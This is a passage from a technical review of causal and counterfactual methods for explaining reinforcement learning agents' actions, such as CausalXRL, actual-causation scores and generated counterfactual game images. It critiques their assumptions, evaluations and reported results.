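The model is a set of Bayesian additive regression trees, which adds up the predictions of many small trees. It gives a range of plausible effects instead of a single number, so step 4 can use an interval. Zhang and colleagues also include the game step in the background, because many things happen at the same stage of a game without causing each other. They hide the game step when they show the graph for a particular moment.

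The published algorithm leaves an important variable, the present value of feature i, out of the background. Suppose the agent makes Ranged units whenever the enemy has many Heavy units. A large number of Heavy units can also fall further than a small one. More Ranged units would then coincide with bigger falls in Heavy units even if the Ranged units never hit anything. The other features may pick up part of the difference in starting numbers, but the method doesn't adjust for it directly. Yu and colleagues avoid the problem because their test includes every present variable.

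### Global and local graphs

CausalXRL produces two kinds of graph from the same fitted models. The global graph summarises all the recorded games and shows only which arrows exist. A local graph applies to one moment in one game and attaches an estimated effect to each arrow.

An effect that is positive in some situations and negative in others may not meet the 95% rule for the global graph. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping the estimates by situation and drawing an arrow if any group shows a consistent effect. This would find more arrows, but each additional group would also increase the chance of finding a false one.

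In Zhang and colleagues' main example, the agent plays blue and is building barracks, while the red enemy is already producing a Heavy unit. The local graph has a positive arrow from blue barracks to blue Ranged units and a negative one from blue Ranged units to red Heavy units. They read this as a promising strategy for weakening the enemy. In the recorded game, the agent then made a Ranged unit, which destroyed the Heavy unit. They also simulated making more blue Heavy units, based on another path in the graph, and one of those destroyed a red Heavy unit. The simulation is the better check because it tests the effect of changing what the agent builds, but it is a single case.

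In the same graph, blue Ranged units and blue Heavy units have negative effects on each other, which forms a feedback loop. The usual definition of a causal graph forbids loops, since a variable cannot be its own cause at a single moment. This loop is not a problem because each arrow runs from the current number of one unit type to a later change in the other, so the graph has no loops when each time step is drawn separately.

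Zhang and colleagues interpret the loop as a trade-off, in which making more of one unit means making fewer of the other. This is plausible because barracks in MicroRTS produce both units, and each unit costs two resources. But the units don't suppress each other on the battlefield. The loop reflects the agent's production choices and its budget. One of the eight experts who tried the tool needed help to understand the loop.

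The loop is also one of the less certain findings. When Zhang and colleagues widened the interval from 95% to 99%, the global graph lost three arrows, including the two that form the loop. Going from 90% to 95% had already removed five, including the arrows from the blue base to blue workers and from red barracks to red Heavy units. By the rules of the game, bases produce workers and barracks produce Heavy units. The method's standard setting of 95% therefore omits some known causes while keeping the loop.

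Zhang and colleagues regard the arrows that remain in all three settings as robust. These arrows are robust against chance, but not necessarily against a hidden confounder, which can produce a correlation strong and stable enough to remain at any interval.

### Predicting actions, and the time it takes

For the computer evaluation, Zhang and colleagues recorded 200 episodes of trained agents in each of four environments and added the action to the features. Their fidelity test compared CausalXRL's predicted actions with those of a linear model and a decision tree that used the state directly. They also timed the construction of the global graph against PC and FCI, two standard discovery algorithms that rely on independence tests.

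| Environment | Features | CausalXRL (% correct) | Decision tree (% correct) | Linear model (% correct) | CausalXRL (seconds) | FCI (seconds) | PC (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 91.4 | 94.1 | 88.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 88.7 | 85.1 | 81.3 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 12.6 |
| PongDuel | 12 | 90.2 | 88.3 | 81.5 | 0.5 | 8.7 | 23.2 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 86.0 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 20.9 |

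CausalXRL does worse than the decision tree in CartPole, the simplest environment, and better in the other three, with the largest margin in MicroRTS-Lite. The comparison doesn't show whether the causal graph is responsible for these gains, because CausalXRL also uses a stronger prediction method. For each cause of the action, it fits a set of regression trees that take as input that cause and features that the graph does not count as causes. It then averages the predictions, giving more weight to those from causes with stronger arrows in the graph. A fair test of the graph would compare CausalXRL with the same kind of model given all the features and no graph, but the published comparison has no such baseline.

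The test also covers only steps where the local graph has at least one arrow to the action. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many steps this excludes. A user would also encounter the excluded steps, where they could learn nothing from the graph about why the agent acted.

In MicroRTS-Lite, CausalXRL ran about 15 times faster than FCI and 42 times faster than PC, but the comparison doesn't include the method of Yu and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues argue that independence tests become extremely slow as variables are added, because algorithms such as PC may have to repeat the test with many sets of background variables. But the method of Yu and colleagues needs only one test for each possible arrow, since the order in time determines which variables to adjust for. At 14 features, even the slower algorithms finish in under half a minute, so speed matters mainly for much larger graphs.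 Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that graphs with hundreds of variables remain a challenge for their method as well.

Zhang and colleagues claim only that the graph is a surrogate for the policy's behaviour, and a prediction test can support that claim. But the test does not show that the graph is accurate in situations outside the recorded trajectories.

Other researchers have recently modeled the environment and reported how well their models predict it. In *Explaining Agent Interactions through their Causal Behavior and Counterfactuals*, Islam, Barua and colleagues (2026) learn a structural causal model of a simulated mobile network and use it to trace causal chains and generate counterfactuals. They report that the model closely approximates how the network changes from step to step. ExplainableSCM, from da Costa Cunha and colleagues, fits a neural network to predict the next state without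 discovering a graph, and measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in each input. The predictions are almost perfect, with a correlation of 0.997. But Yu and colleagues' network also learned to predict the number of depots, partly from the clock, which works only as long as the agent keeps behaving the same way.

### What the chosen features leave out

Both main methods assume no hidden confounders. Zhang and colleagues justify this by saying that their features include all the relevant state variables. That claim is true in CartPole, because four numbers completely describe the cart and the pole. It is doubtful in MicroRTS, because the agent sees the whole board while the graph contains only counts.

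Replacing the board with counts can create a confounder where there was none. Suppose an enemy unit approaches the agent's base, and the agent responds by making Ranged units while the enemy kills some workers. The features leave out positions, so the graph could show Ranged units reducing the number of workers. The same could happen in Build-Marine, where Yu and colleagues reduced hundreds of observed variables to six.

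Measuring something related to the hidden factor helps, but only partly. In simulations by da Costa Cunha and colleagues of decisions about doses, prices and advertising, a hidden factor affected the best choice, and the recorded decision-maker had a biased idea of it. They then estimated from the records how well a new policy would do. Including a noisy measurement of the hidden factor cut the average error from 0.39 to 0.20, but the correlation between the estimates and the true results was only about 0.17. CausalXRL similarly uses the game step as a stand-in for everything that changes over the course of a game.

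Some discovery algorithms allow for hidden confounders. *ERCI* (Wang, Du and colleagues) applies one of these, GFCI, to an agent's training data. The variables are recurring segments of the action sequence, such as the stages of an overtaking manoeuvre, and the outcome is the total reward. GFCI marks some links as uncertain. If it's unclear whether one segment causes another, *ERCI* assumes that it does. If the direction is unclear, *ERCI* treats whichever usually comes first as the cause.

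Wang and colleagues also replace two-headed arrows with one-way arrows. In GFCI's graphs, a two-headed arrow indicates a hidden common cause, so this step discards the algorithm's evidence of confounding. The consequences are limited when the graph only helps to select past experiences for further training, but more serious when the same graph is offered to people as an explanation.

The variables can also be unsuitable even when none are hidden. Suppose the state included both the number of depots and the supply limit, and the limit was always a fixed multiple of the number of depots. Neither variable would add information to the other, so Yu and colleagues' rule would remove the arrows from both. Zhang and colleagues' procedure for choosing features should catch such cases. Experts propose features separately, debate them while watching the same replays, and then vote. Features that duplicate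 a simpler one do not qualify.

Researchers have also tried to learn the variables themselves. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains single steps by separating the state into factors that affect the agent's actions and rewards and factors that don't. An expert no longer has to list the variables, but someone still has to work out what each learned factor means. The data also may not determine these factors uniquely. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, examine when the parts of a causal world model can be recovered from data, and which alternative versions would fit the data equally well.

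### What the agent never tried

Even a complete set of variables is not enough to learn the causal graph if the agent always behaves in the same way. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) show in *Bad Habits* how a settled policy creates misleading correlations in its own data, and they call this effect policy confounding.

In one example, an agent sees a green or a purple signal at the start of a maze and must walk to the goal of the same colour. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the right goal and -1 for reaching the wrong one. A trained agent takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one, so its position indicates which signal it saw. In recorded trajectories, the agent's position near the end predicts the reward perfectly, and also knowing the signal does not improve the prediction.

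A test like Yu and colleagues' would therefore find no arrow from the signal to the reward, even though the signal affects the reward. An agent placed at the green goal would receive a reward of 1 after a green signal and −1 after a purple one. If the agent acted randomly, predicting the reward would require both the position and the signal, so the test would find the arrow. Suau and colleagues studied what agents learn to ignore rather than causal discovery, but a discovery method applied to the same trajectories would be affected by the same correlation.

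In experiments, agents did fall into this trap. When ice in the maze pushed agents from one path to the other, those trained only on data from their latest policy could no longer choose the right goal. Agents that also learned from a store of 100,000 earlier steps coped well, but those with a store of only 10,000 got worse. Taking random actions 20% of the time prevented the problem in this maze. Added randomness was not always enough in another task, where the agent had to collect a key before going to a door.

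These are small grid worlds, and Suau and colleagues do not determine how common the problem is in realistic settings. The follow-up *Breaking Habits* (2025) cites five other studies that report evidence of it.

For causal discovery, data from early in training, when the agent still makes mistakes, can be more informative than data from the finished agent. Zhang and colleagues recorded only trained agents in their computer evaluation. Those recordings suit a surrogate that has to match the agent's usual behaviour, but they are a poor basis for learning what would happen if the agent did something unusual. Recording more of the same behaviour would not fix this. Bareinboim and colleagues show that different decision processes can fit the same observed data and still have different optimal policies.

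### Changing the agent's actions on purpose

Deliberate interventions can add the variety that recorded trajectories lack. Cai and colleagues build them into training in a simulated communication network, where one fault triggers others and the agent can act directly on individual faults. Anything that changes after an intervention must come later in the causal order than the fault acted on. If something stays the same, that is evidence that no causal path leads to it from that fault. The method uses these differences to orient the graph's arrows, removes redundant arrows, and uses the resulting graph to narrow the agent's choices.

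The approach needs an action for every state variable, which most environments do not offer. A StarCraft II agent, for example, cannot set the number of enemy units to zero. Cai and colleagues had to build their own test environment because no public benchmark allowed direct interventions on the state. They still assume there are no hidden confounders.

The method in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) needs much less control. The researchers let a trained agent choose its actions as usual, but add a small random shift to each one before it takes effect. Because the shifts are random, like treatment assignments in a randomised trial, no hidden factor can influence both the shifts and the reward.

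Their method compresses all the states and actions of an episode into a single number Z and fits a model in which Z causes the total reward Y, rather than looking for a graph of many variables. The compression is good if the small model and the full system respond similarly to the shifts. For example, if shifting the early actions raises the real reward, the corresponding change in Z should raise the predicted reward by a similar amount. Kekić and colleagues prove that an exact compression is unique, apart from its scale and zero point, under certain conditions, one of which is that the noise in each variable is additive.

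People can then examine which states and actions contribute most to Z, and when. Kekić and colleagues report that this revealed biases and failures in policies trained for a pendulum task and robot table tennis. The result explains why a policy does well or badly over a whole episode, but it doesn't trace how a single action leads to a reward through named variables. The method also requires running the agent again with altered actions, so someone with only recorded trajectories cannot use it.

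## How can an action be traced back to earlier events?

In the grid world, one good answer to "why did it move right?" was that the agent had picked up the blue key earlier. A forward causal chain can't include that event because it starts at the action. To find the earlier event, a method has to follow the arrows backwards, from the action to the present state and then to earlier states and actions.

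If the policy uses only the current state, a backward explanation has to correctly describe how the earlier event changed the state, which depends on the environment, and how that change affected the action, which depends on the policy.

### Nudging an earlier variable

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Causal explanation for reinforcement learning*, give the action its own node in the causal graph. (A different group wrote *ERCI*.) In an action influence model, actions are only labels on arrows, so nothing in the model can cause an action. In their graph, arrows run from every state variable to the action, from each time step to the next, and between some variables within a step. The method takes this graph as given and learns only the equations, by fitting each variable to its direct causes in recorded trajectories.

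The main example is an agent that decides each day how much water to give a crop. It observes the humidity H, the solar radiation D and the crop's weight C. The importance of state variable i for the agent's action is

wᵢ = |A(sᵢ + δ) − a| / δ

where a is the action the agent took, δ is a small nudge, and A(sᵢ + δ) is the action it would have taken if variable i had been higher by δ. The method repeats the calculation with a downward nudge and averages the two results.

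This is a counterfactual in the strict sense because the calculation includes the abduction step. Wang and colleagues assume additive noise, so if the fitted equation predicts a crop weight of 0.42 and the crop weighs 0.44, the noise is 0.02. The method keeps that 0.02, raises the humidity, and recomputes the crop's weight and then the irrigation. The score belongs to both the causal and counterfactual families because it requires a causal graph and is used to answer a "what if" question.

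Humidity affects irrigation directly, as an input to the policy, and indirectly, through the crop's weight, which is also an input. A saliency map, which changes one input at a time and measures how much the output changes, captures only the direct effect. Wang and colleagues report that their method gives humidity a higher score because it includes both effects.

Their published equations suggest that the difference should be small. The policy is

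irrigation = (D² − 0.4H)(1.6C + 0.2) / 0.6

On the day analysed, H is 0.12, C is 0.44 and D is 0.70, so the agent gives 0.67 units of water. Raising the humidity by 0.1 directly lowers this amount by 0.06, which gives humidity an importance of 0.60. Under the equation for crop growth, humidity's indirect effect through the crop's weight can change that score by at most about 0.03. This effect lowers the score if the crop is too dry, because extra humidity then makes the crop heavier and the policy gives heavier crops more water, which offsets part of the direct reduction.

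The graph also gives a score to precipitation, which a saliency map cannot score because the policy never observes it. Humidity is 0.3 times the previous day's humidity plus 0.7 times the precipitation, so precipitation gets about 0.7 times the importance of humidity.

### Importance over time

To trace an action further back, Wang and colleagues join copies of the graph, one for each time step, and slightly change a variable in an earlier copy. They assume the equations are the same at every time step. In the irrigation example, raising yesterday's humidity by 0.1 raises today's by 0.03 and lowers today's irrigation by about 0.018. Through this path, yesterday's humidity has an importance of 0.18 and humidity two days ago about 0.05.

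Irrigation is a continuous action, so even a small nudge changes it slightly. In Blackjack, the agent can only draw another card or stick, and a small nudge usually changes nothing. The total of its hand gets a score of zero at most steps, although the decision obviously depends on it. For such cases, Wang and colleagues offer a variant based on the Q-value, which is the return the agent can expect if it takes a given action and then follows its policy:

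wᵢ = |Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)| / δ

Here s′ and a′ are the state and action after the nudge. This score can be above zero even when the action stays the same, but it may then reflect how good the situation is rather than why the agent acted. In an example from the paper's appendix, the reward is 100 × S₂ + a × S₁, and the agent picks an action a between −1 and 1. The best action depends only on whether S₁ is negative, yet a change in S₂ shifts the Q-value 100 times as much as an equal change in S₁. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend the action-based score by default and the Q-value score as a supplement.

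Wang and colleagues' main results over time use the Q-value score. They fitted the equations to 50,000 games of Blackjack and measured how earlier events affected the agent's fourth decision in one game. The noise in these equations is the random draw of cards, so the counterfactual game uses the same cards. The hand's total was about equally important at every earlier step, because an extra point early on is still an extra point later. The dealer's visible card was also equally important throughout, since it never changes. The agent's own earlier actions mattered more the closer they were to the fourth step, which they explain by saying that distant actions should generally matter less.

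That last result is hard to interpret because sticking ends the game. If the agent had stuck at its second decision, it would never have made a fourth, so the score for an earlier draw can't measure its effect on a later choice the agent would have faced anyway.

In Lunar Lander, the most complex of the four tests, the agent is a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning. The scores suggested three phases. During free fall, the spacecraft's angle, rotation and sideways speed mattered most. Its vertical speed became more important as it approached the ground, and its sideways position and speed were especially important at touchdown. In this test, the causal graph added little to a saliency map, which gave similar results except for position and angle, the variables with an extra path to the action through the landing legs. Looking back in time also added little, because the steps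 are so short that scores for the previous step were close to those for the current one.

### How much depends on the graph?

In another test, a car must cover a fixed distance as fast as possible and stop at the end. The policy accelerates until the remaining distance falls to a threshold, then brakes. (The printed formula has these two actions the wrong way round.) The policy uses only the remaining distance, but the distance already travelled gets the same peak importance, 0.502, because the graph has an arrow from distance travelled to distance remaining.

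Wang and colleagues regard this as an advantage over a saliency map, which would give the distance travelled a score of zero. They argue that distance travelled is the physical source of the change. But the two distances always add up to the same total, so the data would fit a causal arrow between them in either direction. If the arrow were reversed, a small change to the distance travelled would not affect the remaining distance, and the distance travelled would have an importance of zero. The score therefore depends on the direction of the arrow as well as on the policy, which is the same in both cases.

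A score of zero is also ambiguous. The car's speed at the previous step scores zero throughout, even though speed determines how far the car has moved, presumably because the nudge is too small to carry the car across the braking threshold within one step. A larger nudge gives non-zero scores at more steps but lowers the peaks, so scores from nudges of different sizes can't be compared.

The method also learns an equation for the action, although it assumes access to the policy. For Lunar Lander, where the agent fires one of three engines or does nothing, Wang and colleagues fitted the equations with linear regression. They report no accuracy for the equations and acknowledge that errors in them would bias the scores. If the arrows and equations are right, the method measures how sensitive an action was to small changes in the past. This is useful for quantities like humidity, but it doesn't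 show whether a much larger change would have mattered.

### Reasons for reasons

People usually ask for a reason rather than a number. *Causal Explanations Over Time* (Dhami and Kersting, 2025) presents a method that turns a causal graph into sentences, called temporal structural causal explanations. The method needs a graph in which every arrow has a positive or negative weight.

Their first example is a fictional patient, Hans, whose data contain his age, nutrition, health and mobility for each year. A user can ask why his mobility is below average. For each direct cause of mobility, the method picks one of two words:

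- "Because" applies if the cause pushed in the direction of the outcome. The arrow is positive and both values are on the same side of their averages, or it is negative and they are on opposite sides.
- "Although" applies if the cause pushed the other way.

An optional rule adds "mostly" to the strongest cause. The method then repeats the process for each cause, and for the causes of those causes, down to a chosen depth. The graph has a copy of each variable for every year, so a variable's own earlier value can be one of its causes. The result is a tree of reasons, each with a date. For example, Hans's health is below average because it was poor the year before and because he is old, although his nutrition is good.

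The tree can also grow forward in time by following the arrows to effects instead of causes. If those effects have not happened yet, there is no outcome to explain, and the sentences only describe each effect as positive or negative.

Trees over many time steps become repetitive. When a variable has the same reasons in consecutive years, the method describes those years in one sentence, such as one stating that Hans's mobility has been consistently poor for three years. It starts a new sentence when the reasons change. The method can also ignore short interruptions in noisy data, so a merged sentence may cover a year in which the reasons were different.

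The rules apply to one arrow at a time, which can be misleading. In the equations that generate Hans's data, age affects health directly with a weight of −0.2. But age also improves nutrition with a weight of 0.5, and nutrition improves health with a weight of 0.6, so this indirect path adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The total effect of age is therefore +0.1, and older patients in this invented population are healthier on average, yet the explanation gives Hans's age as a reason for his poor health. Following both paths, as Wang and colleagues do, would avoid this problem.

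Dhami and Kersting also note that their "why" is not directly tied to counterfactuals. An explanation can say that an outcome happened "because" of some cause even if changing that cause would have left the outcome on the same side of the average.

### A scripted player in CoinRunner

To apply the method to an agent, Dhami and Kersting built CoinRunner, a small grid game with a coin, a power-up, an enemy and a goal. The player loses one point per second until it reaches the goal. Running into the enemy earns nine points if the player has the power-up and ends the game if it doesn't.

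The agent followed a script instead of learning to play. It collected the power-up, ran into the enemy, then went to the goal, with slight random deviations. One graph can't describe this behaviour well, because the agent's target depends on what is left on the board. The researchers therefore divided the 500 recorded games into three contexts: both the power-up and the enemy are present, only the enemy is, or neither is. The method switches to the graph for the current context.

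Dhami and Kersting learned the graphs with three methods. Lasso is a form of regression that sets weak influences to zero. VARLiNGAM fits a linear model over time and uses the shape of the noise to decide which way the arrows point. The Granger test checks whether one variable's past helps to predict another. All three methods used a lag of one time step. Dhami and Kersting say only that they assume, for the moment, that the resulting graphs are causal.

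The graphs gave these reasons when the researchers asked why the player, called Mario, was targeting the enemy:

| Reason | Lasso | VARLiNGAM | Granger |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was already targeting the enemy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It had not yet collided with the enemy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It had collected the power-up | Yes | No | Yes |
| The power-up was no longer on the board | Yes | No | Yes |
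| The enemy was still on the board | No | Yes | No |

The agent follows a script, so we know the right answer is that it has the power-up and the enemy is still there. None of the three explanations includes both facts. This may be partly because Dhami and Kersting limited the number of reasons in each answer. Switching graphs also makes the right answer harder to find, since the facts that define a context barely change within it. The researchers added a little noise to the data, along with some frames from the edges of each context.

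All three answers also include the fact that the agent was already targeting the enemy. That fact predicts the next step well but doesn't explain why the agent was targeting the enemy in the first place. To explain that, the tree would have to go back to the moment when the agent switched targets, where a different graph applies.

Some of the forward explanations are wrong or misleading. According to the VARLiNGAM graph, colliding with the enemy has a positive effect on the power-up being on the board, but nothing in the game's rules would produce this effect. In the Lasso and Granger graphs, targeting the enemy has a negative effect on killing it in the next step. The agent needs more than one step to target the enemy, collide with it and kill it, so a graph of effects one step ahead does not show why the agent targets the enemy.

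The CoinRunner example shows that the method can produce readable reasons from recorded behaviour, but not that those reasons are correct for a trained policy, whose rule nobody knows in advance. The method also assumes that effects are linear, which is more plausible for a short script than for a neural network.

### Comparison with LEWIS and causal Shapley values

Dhami and Kersting also compared their method with two others, using Hans's population instead of an agent. LEWIS estimates the probability that changing a feature would reverse a classifier's decision. Shapley values divide a prediction among the input features according to how much each contributes when added to different combinations of the others. The causal version accounts for which features come before others in the causal order.

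LEWIS and causal Shapley values both need a classifier to explain, so the researchers trained models to predict whether a patient's mobility was below average and examined 100 patients for whom it was. For several of them, the LEWIS scores were close to zero for every feature. The scores also varied between patients, especially for the previous year's mobility. Causal Shapley values were also large for the previous year's mobility, and they were larger for the previous year's health than for the current year's. The new method attributed Hans's three years of poor mobility to his poor mobility the year before and his weak health.

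Dhami and Kersting rightly call this a "very asymmetric comparison". Their own method received the full causal graph and described its arrows, while the other two explained the output of a trained classifier. The researchers had no measure of which explanation was better, so the test shows that the methods produce different kinds of answer, but not that a tree of reasons is more accurate.

### What counts as an actual cause?

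An importance score or the sign of an arrow isn't enough to determine whether something caused a particular action. Suppose an agent avoids a corridor that contains both ice and an enemy, either of which would have been enough to make it do so. If only one is removed, the agent still avoids the corridor because of the other. A simple test that removes one factor at a time would therefore find no cause.

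Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a formal definition that handles such cases. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, apply it to Markov decision processes, extending *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*. Slightly simplified, a set of variables X is a weak cause of an action if:

1. X had its actual values and the agent took the action.
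2. There is a set of other variables W, called the witness set, and a way of changing both X and W that makes the agent act differently.
3. Changing all or part of W while X keeps its actual values leaves the action the same.

A weak cause X is an actual cause if no smaller part of X is also a weak cause. In the corridor example, the ice is an actual cause. If the witness is the enemy's absence, the agent still avoids the corridor when there is ice and enters it when there isn't. The enemy is also an actual cause, by the same argument.

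The definition also gives a measure of responsibility, 1/(1 + |W|), where |W| is the number of variables in the witness set. The witness set for the ice has one variable, so the ice's responsibility is 1/2. If the ice had been the only obstacle, the set would have been empty and the ice's responsibility would have been 1.

Checking every possible cause and witness quickly becomes impractical, even though an exact algorithm exists. Nashed and colleagues therefore focus on a procedure called Mean RESP, which works as follows for a candidate cause X:

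1. Choose a witness set W and new values for it.
2. Run the policy with all or part of W changed and X as it was. If the action changes, discard this witness.
3. Keep W changed, try other values of X, and record the share of them for which the action changes.
4. Divide that share by 1 + |W|, and average over all the witnesses.

A score above zero means that X is a weak cause. For large problems, the procedure can test a random sample of sets and values. Sampling can miss a real cause, but it never produces a false one, because every positive score comes from a case that satisfies the definition. Nashed and colleagues prove that 100 samples have less than a 1% chance of missing a cause with a true score of 0.05.

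### A robot and its repair station

Nashed and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that crosses a small map to reach one of four goals. Its state consists of its location, the number of steps until it breaks down, and whether its square is normal, hazardous or a repair station. In one situation, the robot moves left when it is two steps from breaking down. The number of steps left gets the highest score, 0.85, followed by the robot's location at 0.68 and the type of square at 0.60. If the robot had gone straight to the nearest goal, it would have broken down on the way.

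As in the earlier paper, rewards and transition probabilities can also be causes. In one version of the example, the designers reward the robot for repairs. Only the third goal's reward is a cause of the robot's move left, with a score of 0.55. The first goal's reward makes no difference because the robot has learned that it earns more reward by going to a repair station and staying there. This points to a mistake in the reward that an explanation based only on the robot's state would not reveal.

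None of these causes is an earlier event. The time to failure reflects how long ago the robot was last repaired, but the explanation gives only the present number. Similarly, it would include the fact that the agent is holding the blue key, but not that it picked up the key at step 8. The analysis works backwards through the calculation that produced the decision, in which the values of future states determine the value of the present one. Tracing the decision to a past event would require an additional model of how the present state came about.

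Some of the causes also depend on impossible situations. For example, one cause of the robot moving up is that it is on a normal square, because at a repair station it would have stopped for repairs. But the map determines where the repair stations are, so changing the square's type without changing the robot's location produces a state the robot can never be in. Wang and colleagues include arrows between variables within a step to avoid such states.

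### Which definition, and which policies?

The original version of Halpern and Pearl's definition required the action to stay the same only when the whole witness set changed. The updated version also requires this when any part of the set changes. Nashed and colleagues compared both versions with Shapley values in Lunar Lander, Taxi, Blackjack and a motorway simulation, using 60 states from each.

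The two definitions sometimes agreed less with each other than with the Shapley values. When the researchers kept only the top-ranked causes, the ones a user would see, the lists differed by roughly 10–20% on average. Part of an explanation can therefore depend on a technical choice that the user never sees. The test can't show which definition is best, because there was no correct answer to compare the lists with.

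The policies in these tests included neural networks. Mean RESP runs the policy itself on each changed state, so it needs neither a learned causal graph nor a surrogate model. For a trained agent, it therefore measures more directly than the other two methods which current variables mattered, as long as the changed states are possible. A neural network does not store rewards and transitions in a form that anyone can change and interpret, so Nashed and colleagues say that questions about them can't be answered usefully for these policies.

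Nashed and colleagues also stress that their method cannot explain why an action turned out as it did. If the robot moves left and slips onto the wrong square, the method can explain the decision to move left but not the slip. Explaining a run that went wrong often requires both. They point to work by Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) that comes closer to doing this. Those researchers apply actual causation to what several agents observed and did during a run, and ask what would have happened if the agents had acted differently.

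## What change in the situation would have changed the action?

Importance scores show which variables mattered to an action, but not how different the situation would have had to be for the agent to act otherwise. A counterfactual state answers this with a concrete example. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019) introduced the idea, and Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, developed it. They look for a minimal change to the real state that makes the policy choose a different action:

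minimise d(s, s′) subject to π(s′) = a′

Here s is the real state, s′ the changed one, a′ the action the user asks about, and d a measure of distance. If any other action will do, the condition becomes π(s′) ≠ π(s). The methods differ mainly in how they measure distance and where they look for s′.

### Checking every nearby state

The problem has an exact solution when the state is a short list of variables with few possible values. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, add up the differences between numerical variables, such as coordinates, and count 1 for each category that differs, such as a colour. Their search then works outwards from the real state:

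1. Ask the policy for its action in every state one unit away.
2. If the action is the same as before, add that state to the "robustness region" and go on to its neighbours.
3. If the action is different, record the state as a counterfactual and go no further in that direction.
4. Keep the recorded states with the smallest distance.

The search runs the policy itself, so it avoids errors from a surrogate model. It also always finds the nearest counterfactual, because the policy picks the original action in every closer state.

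One test used Taxi, in which a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid collects a passenger from one of four landmarks and takes them to another. When the taxi was at the passenger's landmark, the trained agent picked the passenger up. The robustness region had three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi by one row, or the passenger to another landmark, made the agent drive instead.

One of these two changes moves the taxi by a single square and the other moves the passenger across the map, but the distance measure treats them as equally small because the landmark is a categorical variable. The user chooses the variables and their types, and another choice could give a different nearest state. Elashkin and Grumberg acknowledge that the explanations are only as good as this choice.

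The full search has to visit every state in the robustness region. A shorter version stops after the first distance at which it finds a counterfactual. Even the shorter version would be infeasible for an agent whose input is thousands of pixels.

### Drawing a changed image

When the input is an image, the closest counterfactual can also be a poor explanation, because the smallest change that alters a neural network's output is often noise that people can't see. One alternative is to find the most similar real image in which the agent acted differently. Olson and colleagues tried this with 25 million recorded frames of the Atari game Space Invaders, but the nearest match sometimes had many more or fewer enemies than the original.

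Their own method draws a new image instead:

1. An encoder compresses the game image into 16 numbers. During training, a second network tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from these numbers, and the encoder learns to make this impossible.
2. A generator learns to rebuild the image from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities. It has to get everything relevant to the action from the probabilities.
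3. To produce a counterfactual, the method takes the agent's internal representation of the state and shifts it gradually until the policy favours the new action.
4. The generator combines the resulting action probabilities with the original 16 numbers and draws the changed image.

The method measures distance in a compressed version of the agent's internal representation, so a change that is small there may not be small on the screen.

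Olson and colleagues tested the method on an agent that could not see its own ship in Space Invaders. The ship never moved in the counterfactual images for this agent, which was a clue to the flaw. But some images showed impossible situations. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the generator once drew two submarines, although its training data never contained more than one.

The training does not ensure that the agent chooses the intended action when given the finished image. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) therefore measured validity, the share of counterfactuals for which the agent chooses the intended action. Validity for Olson and colleagues' method was only 17–28% across five agents playing Pacman and Space Invaders.

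Huber and colleagues treat the problem as image translation, like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. They group recorded states by the agent's action and train a network to translate a state from one group to another. The training rewards images that look real, that a classifier assigns to the intended action, and that the network can translate back into the original. The method needs only recorded states and actions, not access to the agent's internal workings.

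The newer method had a validity of 46–70% and changed fewer pixels than the older one. For one Pacman agent, it altered 27% of the pixel values, compared with 67% for the older method. Without steps to improve the data, such as removing duplicates and balancing the actions, validity for that agent fell from 59% to 45%.

The agents in these tests see the last four frames, so they can detect motion. GANterfactual-RL generates only the latest frame, and Huber and colleagues copied it four times to test the agent's response. They therefore measured validity on scenes in which nothing moves.

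### Why validity is not enough

*SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024) generates all four frames and uses a saliency map to concentrate the changes on the pixels that most influence the agent. The earlier *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2023) trains a small surrogate model to imitate the agent using the positions and speeds of objects. It searches for a counterfactual on the surrogate, then redraws the scene to match instead of generating images from scratch. Finally, it checks the result on the original agent, a step that Madumal and colleagues' distal explanations lack.

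Samadi and colleagues tested the methods on agents trained with three learning algorithms, in Atari games and in simulated highway and roundabout driving. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the three agents. "Action-invariant encoder" is Olson and colleagues' method.

| Method | Highway: valid (%) | Highway: pixels changed (%) | Roundabout: valid (%) | Space Invaders: valid (%) |
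|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-invariant encoder | 81–100 | 89–99 | training failed | 71–100 |
| GANterfactual-RL | 74–78 | 59–80 | 28–82 | 30–35 |
| SAFE-RL | 99–100 | 49–58 | 60–100 | 46–57 |
| Policy distillation | 87–97 | 1.5–1.9 | 61–87 | not tested |

In Space Invaders, the two older methods rank in the opposite order to the one Huber and colleagues found. The agents and training settings differed, but Samadi and colleagues also noticed that the older method repeatedly generated the same scenes. If one stock image reliably makes the agent move left, a method can reach 100% validity by showing that image for every original state. Olson and colleagues had warned that a high probability of the new action is a misleading measure, because obviously fake images can produce it too.

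Validity also depends on how large a change the method allows. In the policy distillation method, a weight λ sets how much reaching the new action matters relative to staying close to the original state. For one highway agent, lowering λ from 0.99 to 0.1 reduced the share of pixels changed from 1.9% to 0.4%, but validity fell from 97% to 22%.

### A similar state may be out of reach

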